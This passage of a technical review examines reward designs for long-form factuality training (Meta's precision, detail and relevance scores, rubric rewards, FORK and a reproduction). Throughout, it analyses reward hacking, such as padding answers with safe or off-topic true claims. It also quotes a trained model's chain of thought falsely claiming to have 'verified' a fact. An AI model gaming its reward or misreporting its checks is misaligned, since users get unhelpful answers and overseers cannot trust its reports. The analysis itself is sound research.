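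The checklist is closer to recall in the stricter sense. To build it, Li and colleagues had the pretrained model answer each training question, extracted the claims, and checked them against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. A language model then removed duplicates and unimportant facts from the supported claims. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced an average of 38 supported claims per question to a list of 11. During training, a verifier marks each listed fact as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it, or missing from it. If an answer states six of eleven facts correctly, gets one wrong and omits four, its recall score is 6/11 and its precision score on the list is 6/7. The full reward combines these two scores with the truthfulness score for all the answer's claims.

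A true but trivial claim adds nothing to the recall score unless it is on the list, so the sisters' names would not help. The list has gaps because it contains only facts that the pretrained model produced and that Wikipedia supports. The score can also reward length indirectly, because the model doesn't see the list while writing and can match more entries by making more claims. That may be why a list of 11 facts led to answers with more than 40 supported claims.

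A checklist also does not keep the rest of the answer accurate. When Li and colleagues trained the pretrained model on the checklist scores without the truthfulness score, precision fell below its starting level on LongWiki, LongFact and Factory. GPT-4.1 still rated the trained model's answers better on 95.0% of LongFact questions and 81.5% of Factory questions. The checklist method beat the claim count on most measures, but it also replaced FActScore with the truthfulness score, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the checklist.

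### Why a count helped at Baidu and not at Meta

Adding log(1+F) to a precision reward lowered the win rate from 43.5% to 36.9% at Meta, while adding a count raised it by 40 points at Baidu. The results probably differ partly because the starting models did. Baidu's distilled model gave about 26 supported claims per LongFact answer, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 36.8 before any factuality training. This comparison is rough because the laboratories used different checkers, but there are probably more useful facts to add to a thin answer. Llama was also a finished assistant, so its answers may have been harder to beat.

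Another possibility is that Baidu's reward contained more than its label suggests. Li and colleagues don't say whether the claim-count run kept the full method's preference bonus and length penalty, either of which could discourage padding. They also don't give the formula for the count.

In a further Baidu experiment, Li and colleagues applied the checklist method without the preference bonus to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, also a finished assistant. LongFact recall rose from .412 to .686, and GPT-4.1 preferred the new answers on 97.6% of questions. A reward for coverage can therefore succeed with a finished assistant without that bonus. This model's answers had also contained little detail at the start, with about 26 supported claims. Low initial detail is therefore the explanation that fits best, though neither laboratory tested it by applying the same count to models that began with different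 amounts of detail.

### The Meta score against a list for each question

In a follow-up, *From Refuse to Richness*, the Xiaomi group (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested a version of Meta's detail score. They argued that any single measure of richness will miss what a particular question requires. For each question, they had two language models each write a rubric of required and optional points, and a third model merge the two. Required points earn up to 0.8 of the coverage score. Optional points earn the rest, but only if the answer covers every required point.

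They compared rewards built from this coverage score with an all-or-nothing accuracy reward, and with the same accuracy reward plus 0.1 × log(1+F) and a relevance score. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B on four sets of questions, where "claims" means factual sentences:

| Reward | Answers fully supported | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | .459 | 16.0 |
| Accuracy | 41.2% | .334 | 11.7 |
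| Accuracy, log count, relevance | 30.8% | .418 | 19.9 |
| Accuracy, rubric, relevance | 27.3% | .499 | 24.9 |
| Rubric | 9.7% | .546 | 36.0 |

With the logarithm and the relevance score, the model made more claims than before training but covered slightly less of the rubrics. Wang and colleagues conclude that these scores can reward supported verbosity without identifying what is missing. Their breakdown by question set weakens that conclusion, because the whole deficit comes from biographies written without a source text. Coverage there fell below .05 under every reward, including the one for rubric coverage alone. On the other three sets together, it rose from .48 to .54. The rubric rewards still did better, as expected when training and testing both use rubrics, but the combined reward also did better on creative writing, where no rubric was involved. GPT-4.1 preferred the answers of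 the model trained with the combined reward to a fixed competitor's on 29.2% of prompts, against 20.6% for the reward with the log count.

On a second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the log count did not restore detail. Claims fell from 19.4 per answer to about 9 with or without it. A plausible reason is the accuracy reward used alongside it. If an answer has 30 supported sentences and no unsupported ones, another sentence gains 0.003 through the logarithm if it passes and loses a full point if it fails, so adding it raises the expected reward only if its chance of passing is above 99.7%. With Meta's smoothed precision, F/(T+1), and the same λ, the threshold would be 88%. The result therefore shows that log(1+F) is too weak to offset an all-or-nothing penalty, but not how it performs alongside smoothed precision.

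## How relevance is judged: comparison with the base model's answer

Chen and colleagues describe an early experiment at Meta in which a model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" Wildes was the New York lawyer who defended John Lennon against deportation in the 1970s. The model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore labels claims without regard to the question, so the answer had high precision and plenty of detail even though it gave no information about Wildes beyond his profession.

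Chen and colleagues point out that a model that recited the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question would be useless but still score very highly on precision and detail. They therefore added a relevance score, which a grader assigns based on both the question and the answer.

### What the grader does

The grader is the base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It receives each of the trained model's answers in a single prompt with the question, but without the chain of thought. It first writes its own answer, then states its criteria, compares the two answers in detail and gives a verdict. The relevance score is 1 if the grader judges the trained model's answer better and 0 if it judges its own better, with no option of a tie. Chen and colleagues multiply this score by μ = 0.1 in the reward.

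The grader decides which answer follows the user's instructions better and is of higher quality. Its own instructions are not to try to verify any facts, to disregard length, and to favour neither its own answer nor the other one. They do not include the word "relevance".

The score measures general preference, and relevance is only part of that. A lecture on immigration law should lose to a biography of Wildes, but a relevant biography could also lose if it is badly organised. The standard is also fixed and modest, since an answer only has to beat what a small model from 2024 would write.

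The answer used for comparison varies a little. The grader writes it with the trained model's answer already in the prompt, so it can borrow from that answer. The grader also writes a new one for every comparison, so four answers to the same question are compared with four different answers. Some of the wins and losses within a group must therefore be due to chance.

### What a win is worth

With μ = 0.1, beating the base model's answer adds as much to the reward as ten percentage points of precision. In the earlier GRPO example, the four answers scored 0.60, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.70 for precision. If only the 0.70 answer beats the base model's, its reward rises to 0.80, and training reinforces it as strongly as the 0.80 answer, which was more precise but lost the comparison.

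When the four answers are equally precise, the verdicts alone determine their advantages. A single win raises the group's mean reward by 0.025, so the winner has an advantage of +0.075 and each of the others has −0.025. With two wins, each winner has an advantage of +0.05 and each loser has −0.05. If all four answers win, or all four lose, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the score, even if one answer is far better than the rest.

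How often that happens depends on how good the trained model has become. If each answer has an independent 50% chance of winning, seven in eight groups contain both winners and losers. At a 90% chance, only about a third do. The score therefore has the most influence when the trained model is about as good as the base model, and less as the trained model improves further.

### Vague, padded, false and honest answers

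A specific answer should beat a vague one that stays on the subject, and this should discourage the vagueness that a precision reward encourages. But the grader does not check facts, so invented details help the base model's answer as much as real ones do. The base model's reply about Bellevue Hospital, which listed a philosopher among the psychiatrists, could easily look better informed than a careful reply. The score can therefore penalise a model for leaving out doubtful details as well as for being vague.

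In either case the penalty is small. In the earlier example with F = 30 and T = 40, replacing ten specific details with safe generalities raised smoothed precision by 0.07. That change still raises the expected reward unless it lowers the chance of winning the comparison by more than about 70 percentage points.

Off-topic additions to a good answer are harder to catch because the grader judges the answer as a whole. If the answer still beats the base model's, the padding isn't penalized. Ten true but irrelevant claims would raise the smoothed precision of the same answer from 0.73 to 0.78, so adding them increases the expected reward unless the chance of winning falls by more than 53 percentage points.

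A confident false answer can win the comparison. The instructions allow this because VeriScore is meant to catch falsehoods, but a false detail can still raise the chance of winning while lowering precision. One extra false claim lowers this answer's smoothed precision by only 0.017, so adding it increases the expected reward if it makes the answer appealing enough to raise its chance of winning by more than 17 percentage points.

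Graders tend to mark down expressions of doubt, which could include an honest "I do not know much about this person". *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether they were right. Given a reference answer, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the predecessor of the Meta grader, recognised 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers as correct, but only 47.8% once they expressed doubt. The figure for Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%, and human judges judged the answers by whether they were correct.

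A larger grader is not necessarily fairer to hedged answers, though. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), which used job-interview answers, Llama-3.1-8B scored hedged answers about a fifth lower than confident ones, and the newer, larger Llama-3.3-70B scored them about a third lower. Neither test compared two long factual answers, but the Meta grader is probably biased against answers that admit ignorance.

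The arithmetic for the question about Wildes is more worrying. The table below uses invented counts for four possible replies and assumes no separate reward for detail. The biography's counts are close to the trained model's averages on biography requests.

| Reply to "Who is Leon Wildes?" | F | T | F/(T+1) | Reward with a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An admission of ignorance and no facts | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
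| His profession and an admission of ignorance | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| A biography, partly guessed | 15 | 32 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| His profession and 20 facts about immigration law | 21 | 21 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The reply about immigration law gets the highest reward even if it loses its comparison and all the others win theirs. For the biography to match it by winning, μ would have to be about 0.5. The recited Wikipedia article does just as well, since 50 supported claims out of 50 earn 0.98 without a win.

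So at this weight, either of the failures that motivated the relevance score can still increase the model's total reward. The score probably helps anyway because GRPO compares answers that the model actually writes. Four answers to the same question are usually similar, and when their precision differs by only a few points, a bonus of 0.1 can decide which of them training reinforces. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers on 54.4% of questions when training included the score and on 43.5% when it did not.

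### Arguments for and against the base model as grader

Chen and colleagues chose this setup largely for convenience. One prompt produces both the reference answer and the verdict, so they did not need to run a separate copy of the base model to write reference answers. The drawback is that the grader can only be the base model. They found that this worked reasonably well and did not try a stronger grader.

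They also wanted a safeguard, because factuality training can make an already helpful model less helpful. Comparing the trained model's answer with the base model's answer checks for this directly. A modest standard is right for this purpose because the aim is to avoid getting worse.

A forced choice also avoids the problem of ratings that barely vary. Chen and colleagues separately asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to rate, from 0 to 10, how much the trained model's reasoning helped its answers. It gave a 9 in the vast majority of cases and an 8 in the rest. Such a rating would be nearly useless as a reward, since scores that hardly vary mostly cancel out under GRPO.

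One objection is that an 8-billion-parameter model is a weak judge. Even good judges disagree about which of two answers is more helpful. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from a different group, combined the verdicts of three stronger models and found that they matched human choices between two Llama models' answers on 74 of 100 questions. A small grader that has to compare against a different answer each time is unlikely to be more consistent than that.

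Another concern is self-preference, the tendency of a grader to favour its own answers, which remains common in current models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. Every model favoured its own answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven ranked it.

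The evidence on the Meta grader itself is more reassuring. *Beyond the Surface* measured self-preference as the gap between the win rate a model gives its own answers and the win rate the three stronger models give them. In one set of comparisons, the gap was 0.2 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, against 25.6 for the same model before its training as an assistant. That test hid who wrote each answer and showed each pair in both orders, whereas the Meta grader has just written one of the two answers and always gets them in the same order. Hiding who wrote the answers may matter for a small model. *UDA* (2025) reports that showing graders the real names lowers self-preference in large models and raises it in smaller ones. Revealing the names slightly weakened self-preference among the eight models Ansari and colleagues tested.

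If the grader's self-preference is a constant bias towards its own answer, it affects all four answers in a group alike. This makes the comparison harder to win, and the main harm is that all four answers lose in more groups, from which the model learns nothing. A bias towards a familiar style would instead reward the trained model for continuing to write like the base model. *Beyond the Surface* gives some reason to expect a style bias, since rewriting both models' answers in the same style reduced self-preference.

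The last objection is that an answer gets no credit for being much better than the base model's. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, studied the same problem in evaluation, where researchers often rank models by comparing each with one fixed opponent. They tried 22 opponents. The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts didn't help rank the others. Mid-ranked opponents gave the most reliable rankings.

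By that standard, the base model is a good opponent at the start of training, when the trained model is about equally strong. The two were still close at the end, when the trained model's win rate was 54.4%, although GPT-4o made those comparisons and the training grader may have judged differently. The objection would matter more in a longer run, or in one that improved the answers more. Using a recent copy of the trained model as the reference would keep the two close in strength, but it would no longer guard against answers becoming worse than the base model's.

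### Judging each sentence with FORK

A finer method would judge the parts of an answer separately and penalize padding even when the answer as a whole is good. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) introduced such a method, FORK, for rubric-based rewards like those in the Xiaomi group's follow-up. Rewarding rubric coverage causes the opposite problem to rewarding precision. The model writes ever longer answers, because any extra sentence might cover another point.

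FORK divides the answer into units of about one sentence. A grader finds the units that help to cover each point in the rubric, and each covered point has one unit of credit to share equally among them. If sentence i is one of K_j sentences that help to cover point j, it gets 1/K_j from that point, and its total credit is

$$c_i = \sum_{j} \frac{m_{ji}}{K_j},$$

where m_ji is 1 if the sentence helps to cover the point and 0 if it doesn't. The grader then sets a threshold for the answer, and a sentence counts as necessary if its credit reaches the threshold. The grader also removes later repetitions. FORK's precision P is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The final reward combines P with the weighted share of the rubric that the answer covers, C:

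$$R_{\text{FORK}} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}.$$

At β = 1, P and C count equally, and a larger β gives coverage more weight. The reward is low whenever either P or C is low, so an answer that is mostly padding gets a low reward even if it covers more points.

Suppose the rubric for Leon Wildes has three equally important points: his profession, the Lennon case and the law firm he founded. An answer has six true sentences: one gives his profession, two describe the Lennon case in different words, and three explain immigration law. The sentence on his profession gets a credit of 1, the two on Lennon get 0.5 each, and the three on immigration law get 0. With a threshold of 0.5 and the repetition removed, two of the six sentences count as necessary. P is 1/3, C is 2/3, and the reward at β = 1 is 0.44.

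If the model cuts the other four sentences, P rises to 1 and the reward rises to 0.80. Under the Meta study's smoothed precision, assuming one claim per sentence, the same cut would lower the score from 0.86 to 0.67.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with several rewards, and had GPT-5.4 assess the results:

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Sentences necessary and correct | Win rate against base model | Length relative to base model |
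|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Rubric coverage alone | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Preference over the base model's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

FORK kept most of the gain in coverage and avoided most of the extra length. Rewarding answers for being preferred to the base model's, the method closest to the Meta relevance score, gave a win rate only 2.6 points lower than FORK's. When the researchers changed the judging prompt, FORK led by 4 points on these questions and trailed by less than 1 point on HealthBench, another set of medical questions. Judging whole answers was therefore enough to produce answers that a grader prefers, but judging sentences gave better coverage with less padding.

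That preference reward had advantages over Meta's. Its grader was a newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had the rubric, explicitly assessed correctness and padding, and could return a tie. The preference also made up the entire reward, while Meta's was a small addition to precision.

Judging single sentences is also harder for a grader than judging whole answers. Ryu and colleagues compared the verdicts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with the majority view of three frontier models. The correlation was 0.85 for choosing between whole answers but only 0.53 when they asked directly whether a sentence was necessary. The credit system avoids that question. In a check on 40 answers, removing the sentences it rated least necessary hardly reduced rubric coverage until 40% of the sentences were gone. When the researchers used the direct question in training instead, the win rate was 44.0%.

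FORK could not simply replace Meta's relevance score. It needs a rubric for every training question, and its grader judges correctness from its own knowledge, without a search. FORK prevented the damage that a coverage reward does to accuracy, but it did not make the model more accurate. GPT-5.4 rated the factual correctness of the FORK model's answers at 4.81 out of 7, slightly below the untrained model's 4.90.

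Its idea of necessity could be combined with VeriScore, though neither group has tried this. If F counted only claims that were both supported and necessary, the reply with one fact about Wildes and twenty about immigration law would score 1/22, or about 0.05, instead of the 0.95 it now gets from smoothed precision.

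## What each score contributed in the Meta study

Chen and colleagues tested their reward by training the same small model several times with different weights on the detail and relevance scores. The relevance score worked about as they had hoped. The evidence for the detail score is weaker, and they didn't use it to train the model whose results they report in the abstract.

### How they trained and tested the model

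All the runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues first tried to select fact-seeking training questions from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, but the language model they used for sorting let too many poor ones through. They then had Llama 4 write 7,000 new questions, giving it as examples real WildChat questions and fact-seeking questions from a part of LongFact that they did not use for testing. They print eight of the new questions, including "What is the purpose of a DNS resolver in a computer network?" None of the eight is about a particular person or event.

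Supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage, used 3,000 of these questions. To get answers for the model to imitate, the researchers prompted the base model with two handwritten examples of careful thinking. In one, about the Pech Merle cave in France, the writer tries to recall the names of the three teenagers who discovered the cave, isn't sure of them, and leaves them out. The prompt therefore demonstrated dropping doubtful details before any reward encouraged doing so, although it also asked for as many specific details as possible.

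The other 4,000 questions were used for DPO and GRPO. In GRPO, the model went through them once and wrote four answers to each. An answer that failed to separate the chain of thought from the final text got a reward of −1.

The researchers tested the models on six sets of questions, using the original VeriScore. To calculate the win rate, they had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with the base model's, deliberately replacing the small Llama grader used in training.

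### Results for the main model

These are the averages over the six sets:

| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Only GRPO improved on the base model in all three columns. DPO reached almost the same precision, but GPT-4o chose its answers far less often. The fine-tuned model's answers contained a quarter fewer supported claims than the base model's, yet GPT-4o chose them about as often, so less detail did not by itself make answers lose comparisons.

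The averages hide large differences between the sets. Arrows run from the base model to the GRPO model:

| Set | Questions | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (questions about specific objects) | 250 | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| Biography | 183 | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| FactBench-Hard (real chatbot prompts) | 532 | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
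| FAVA (information requests) | 141 | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact (fact-seeking instructions) | 241 | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Factory-Hard (difficult, checked by people) | – | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |

Precision rose by about 20 points or more on all six datasets, but nearly all of the lead over the base model in win rate came from LongFact and Biography. The win rate on the other four averaged 50.4%. It may have been highest on LongFact partly because the training questions were modeled on LongFact's. The abstract fairly describes these results as "no degradation" in helpfulness.

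The gain in detail is also uneven. LongFact and FAVA answers hardly changed, while Factory-Hard accounted for about two-fifths of the total increase. The base model's six figures for supported claims average 24.1, but Chen and colleagues report 23.5. A baseline of 24.1 would make the increase 20% rather than 23%.

Factory-Hard had the largest gains in precision and detail but the lowest win rate. The trained model, with 8 billion parameters, gave 20.2 supported claims per answer at 54.8% precision, compared with 10.9 at 22.3% for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. The training did not supply facts about obscure subjects, so the small model probably did not learn the answers to questions that a model eighty times its size answers poorly. More likely, it learned to fill its answers with things it already knew, which may have been only loosely connected with the question. This is an inference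 from the totals, but it is consistent with the reply about Leon Wildes and immigration law and with GPT-4o's slight preference for the base model's answers.

### Changing the weights

To separate the effects of the scores, Chen and colleagues repeated the GRPO stage with different values of λ, the weight on detail, and μ, the weight on relevance:

| Reward | λ | μ | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
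|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (main model) | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

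The abstract that Chen and colleagues published at ICML 2026 introduces a reward that combines precision, detail and relevance, then reports 23.1 points less hallucination and 23% more detail. Those figures come from the run with λ = 0, which did not use the detail score. The body of the paper states this and adds that the main conclusions also hold for λ = 0.01. They do, since that run had 40% more supported claims than the base model and a win rate of 51.8%. But someone who read only the abstract would naturally credit the detail score with the 23% increase, which it did not cause.

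The relevance score did not cause the increase either. The precision-only run had already reached 30.0 supported claims, 28% more than the base model, and adding relevance lowered the number slightly to 29.0.

### Why precision alone did not reduce detail

Chen and colleagues write in the introduction that, in their experiments, a model trained only for factuality learned to give much shorter and less detailed answers. But in the one precision-only run they report, the answers were more detailed than the base model's, by the paper's own definition of detail. The paper gives no word counts for this run, but the answers may still have been shorter, because the total number of supported and unsupported claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1 per answer.

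The paper does not explain the mismatch, so what follows is inference. One possible cause is that the smoothed formula, F/(T+1), slightly favors longer answers, but the effect is tiny at this length. An answer with 56% precision gains 0.004 when it grows from 30 claims to 40, while the rise in precision from the fine-tuned model to the precision-only model added about 0.14. Smoothing may well have kept the model from shrinking its answers to one or two claims, but it probably can't explain 12.5 extra supported claims.

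The starting point matters more. GRPO began from the fine-tuned model, which gave only 17.5 supported claims per answer, compared with 23.5 for the base model. Fine-tuning had taught it to leave things out. Amatya and colleagues saw a similar drop when they fine-tuned Llama on the data that Meta released: supported claims fell from 12.0 to 10.3 on biographies and from 19.8 to 17.1 on AlpacaFact. Their GRPO run, a tenth as long as Meta's, did not reverse the drop. A model in this position can give more correct facts than it does. With about 56% of its claims supported, adding any claim that is more likely than that to be supported raises the expected reward.

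The lengths of the chains of thought and answers during Meta's training fit this account. Both grew quickly at first and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model first learned to give more detail and later refined its reasoning and the accuracy of its answers.

The precision-only model's terse start explains a recovery to the base model's 23.5 supported claims per answer more easily than a rise to 30.0. The additional 6.5 may have come from replacing doubtful specifics with safe statements, which would also explain why the model made 12.0 fewer unsupported claims per answer than the base model. GPT-4o's unfavorable judgments of the answers are consistent with this explanation, as is the paper's comment that some of the facts seemed less relevant to the question.

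The introduction may also describe runs that the paper leaves out. The reply about Leon Wildes came from "early experiments", and there may have been others that used plain F/T as the reward or skipped the initial fine-tuning. Rewards for accuracy can shorten answers. In early runs with an all-or-nothing reward, Wang and colleagues saw a distilled Llama model's answers shorten sharply within a few training steps, and they gave a fixed penalty to any answer too short to judge. However, an all-or-nothing reward is much harsher than a percentage.

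The terse start and the substitution of safe claims look like the best explanation of the published run. Two more runs would test this explanation, one that rewarded precision alone and one that skipped the fine-tuning. For now, the paper's claim about shorter, less detailed answers rests on its fine-tuning stage, earlier research and experiments that nobody outside Meta can inspect.

### What the detail score added

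Adding a small weight on detail without the relevance score lowered the answers' win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, to 36.9%. Supported claims rose from 30.0 to 38.3, while unsupported claims rose only from 10.1 to 10.5. Supported claims therefore made up about 95% of the net increase, compared with about 75% of all claims in the precision-only run. Claims that are supported this often are likely to be easy ones. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant.

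The Meta researchers call the accompanying rise in precision counterintuitive, and the small size of the detail bonus makes it more surprising. With λ = 0.01 and natural logarithms, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only 0.0024 to the reward, while the higher precision adds about twenty times as much. These answers would therefore have scored better under the precision-only reward too, but the precision-only run didn't find them. It would be rash to credit the whole difference to such a small bonus, because one pass through the questions may have been too short, or two runs with the same reward might have differed by this much anyway.

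The larger weight, λ = 0.1, had a clearer effect. Compared with the main model, it added 15.2 supported claims per answer and 6.2 unsupported ones. The added claims were about as reliable as the existing ones, so precision fell by only 1.1 points. But the win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 54.4% to 45.7%, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a return of reward hacking.

Someone who wants a long list of facts to sift through might still choose this version, since its answers contain 88% more supported claims than the base model's and fewer unsupported ones. Chen and colleagues recommend the main model for users who prefer accurate, direct answers and the version with λ = 0.01 for those who prefer more related information.

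### What the relevance score bought

The precision-only run and the main model give the cleanest comparison in the study because they differ only in μ. Adding the relevance score lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one per answer, but raised the win rate by 10.9 points.

Adding relevance had larger drawbacks when the reward also included detail. With λ = 0.01, it lowered precision by 7.4 points and the number of supported claims by 5.5, while raising the win rate by 14.9 points. This makes sense if the model trained for detail without relevance had padded its answers with safe generalities, since removing them would lower both precision and the number of supported claims.

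The relevance score also accounts for most of GRPO's advantage over DPO. Chen and colleagues credit the better answers to both the reward and online training. DPO, which used pairs chosen for precision, had a win rate of 37.8%. GRPO with precision alone reached 43.5%, so moving to online training may have contributed up to 5.7 points. The remaining 10.9 points of GRPO's advantage came with the relevance score.

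The paper reports a single result for each setting, with no repeated runs, error bars or significance tests. Treating each comparison as a coin toss gives a rough margin of error of 2.5 percentage points either way on the average win rate. The gap between 43.5% and 54.4% is far larger than that, but the gap between the main model and the version with λ = 0.01 is not, so the data don't show which of those two GPT-4o would pick more often. The margin also excludes random variation between training runs, which could be measured only by repeating the training. The hardware required may explain why this wasn't done, since a GRPO run used 40 H100 processors to train the model and write its answers, and another 32 for the checking system.

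### Before and after: Bellevue Hospital

The printed answers to "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" show what the main model's training changed. Besides naming a founder for the psychiatric ward and calling Quine a psychiatrist, the base model said that John Watts founded the hospital on 26 April 1738. It also described an 1839 riot in which 13 patients died and an 1865 fire that killed 20 people, and added an annual budget and two awards. Chen and colleagues describe its answer as full of plausible but wrong details.

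The trained model wrote that Bellevue was founded in 1736 as an almshouse, and did not name a founder. It dropped the riot, the fire, the budget and the awards. Unlike the base model, it gave the street address and mentioned insulin coma therapy, an old treatment for schizophrenia. Chen and colleagues take these additions as evidence that training can lead a model to include facts it had learned but previously left out.

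The trained model's answer also left out some useful information. The base model had listed Bellevue's Level I trauma center and its forensic psychiatry unit. The trained model wrote in its chain of thought that the hospital is "a major trauma center" but didn't include this in its answer. It gave the street address and the founding year twice each, and VeriScore can credit both mentions. The base model also repeated itself, so this doesn't show that training increased repetition.

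In its chain of thought, the model also wrote of the address, "This information should be correct, as I've verified it before." It had no search engine and no record of any earlier check, so "checking" here meant recalling the address from memory. The address may well be right, but the model's statement isn't evidence that it was verified.

### One small model and no human readers

The results in these tables all come from one model with 8 billion parameters and may not hold for others. *Only Say What You Know* trained several models with a continuous VeriScore reward based on Meta's. It reports F1, which combines precision with a capped count of supported claims. Average F1 rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. For three Qwen3 models it went from 60.6 to 59.9 (4B), from 65.6 to 65.2 (8B) and from 67.5 to 69.2 (14B). The Qwen3 models could already reason before this training, whereas Llama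 had to learn the format first. The weaker results on Qwen3 are a concern because the method is meant to repair reasoning models, although F1 alone can't show whether precision and detail moved in opposite directions.

The Meta study also doesn't establish how much the reasoning helped. All the trained models in its tables produce a chain of thought before answering, so they can't be compared with a version trained to answer directly under the same reward. The chain of thought might have contributed little to the improvement.

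The evaluation measured detail with the same procedure as the training reward, down to the Google results, though it used different language models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training against one checking system may have fitted the model to that system's quirks.

No human judged the answers. The paper cites an earlier estimate that checking one long answer by hand costs $4, and calls this prohibitive. At that price, checking 200 answers would have cost $800.

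## Reproduction and a simpler rival reward

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of the Meta method. They retrained models with it and four other factuality methods, and none of the five fully matched its published results. Their version of the Meta model was hardly more precise than Llama without this training, and it gave fewer supported claims. But they used only about a tenth of Meta's training budget, so it is unclear whether the method or the smaller budget was responsible.

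### A reproduction on a tenth of the budget

Amatya and colleagues started from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and fine-tuned it on the 3,000 examples that Meta had released. For the GRPO stage, they recovered 3,706 of Meta's 4,000 questions from its DPO pairs. They kept Meta's learning rate, its four answers per question and its use of VeriScore to compute the reward. The detail score had a weight of zero, as in Meta's main model. These were the main departures:

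| | Meta study | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO steps | About 3,700 | 400 |
| Weights that training could change | All of them | A small added set, called an adapter |
| Processors for training and writing answers | 40 H100s | 1 H100 and 1 A100, then 3 A100s for the second run |
| Relevance score | Included | Missing from the first run, included in the second |

The estimate of 3,700 steps assumes one question per step. Chen and colleagues give a batch size of 1, which could also mean one question on each of their 32 training processors. In that case they made only about 125 updates, each averaged over 32 questions and therefore much less noisy.

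In the first run, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on AlpacaFact. These gains of 1.1 and 2.8 points are about a twentieth and a seventh of the published gains, which were 21.2 and 19.5 points. Supported claims per answer fell from 12.1 to 10.9 on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on AlpacaFact, whereas they had risen in Meta's results.

The average reward barely changed during training. Over successive blocks of 80 steps, it was 0.704, 0.704, 0.686, 0.741 and 0.718. The net rise was 0.014, while the reward fluctuated by up to 0.9 between batches.

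Adding the relevance score in the second run made little difference. On the questions used to compare the two runs, precision was 34.2% on biographies and 62.5% on AlpacaFact with the score, and 36.0% and 63.1% without it. The grader preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's only about a third of the time. At a weight of 0.1, those wins added about 0.03 to a mean reward near 0.3.

Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the relevance score on this budget. The score did provide a training signal, however. If each answer has an independent one-in-three chance of winning, about four in five groups of four answers contain both winners and losers.

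### Results before and after relevance filtering

Because VeriScore ignores relevance, Amatya and colleagues had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant, and recalculated the scores with the irrelevant claims filtered out. These are the results for the second run, which used the relevance score:

| Questions | Model | Supported claims | Precision | Supported claims after filtering | Precision after filtering |
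|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Base | 12.0 | 35.1% | 10.6 | 28.3% |
| Biographies | Trained | 10.1 | 34.2% | 9.0 | 30.1% |
| AlpacaFact | Base | 19.9 | 61.8% | 15.9 | 49.1% |
| AlpacaFact | Trained | 17.6 | 62.4% | 13.2 | 47.1% |

Before filtering, the trained model was slightly less precise than the base model on biographies and slightly more precise on AlpacaFact. Filtering reversed the order on both sets. None of these differences in precision is statistically significant, so they give no good reason to prefer either model. The trained model's only significant gain was in F1@K on filtered biographies, from .325 to .342. That gain was no longer significant when the researchers updated K from 20 to 23.

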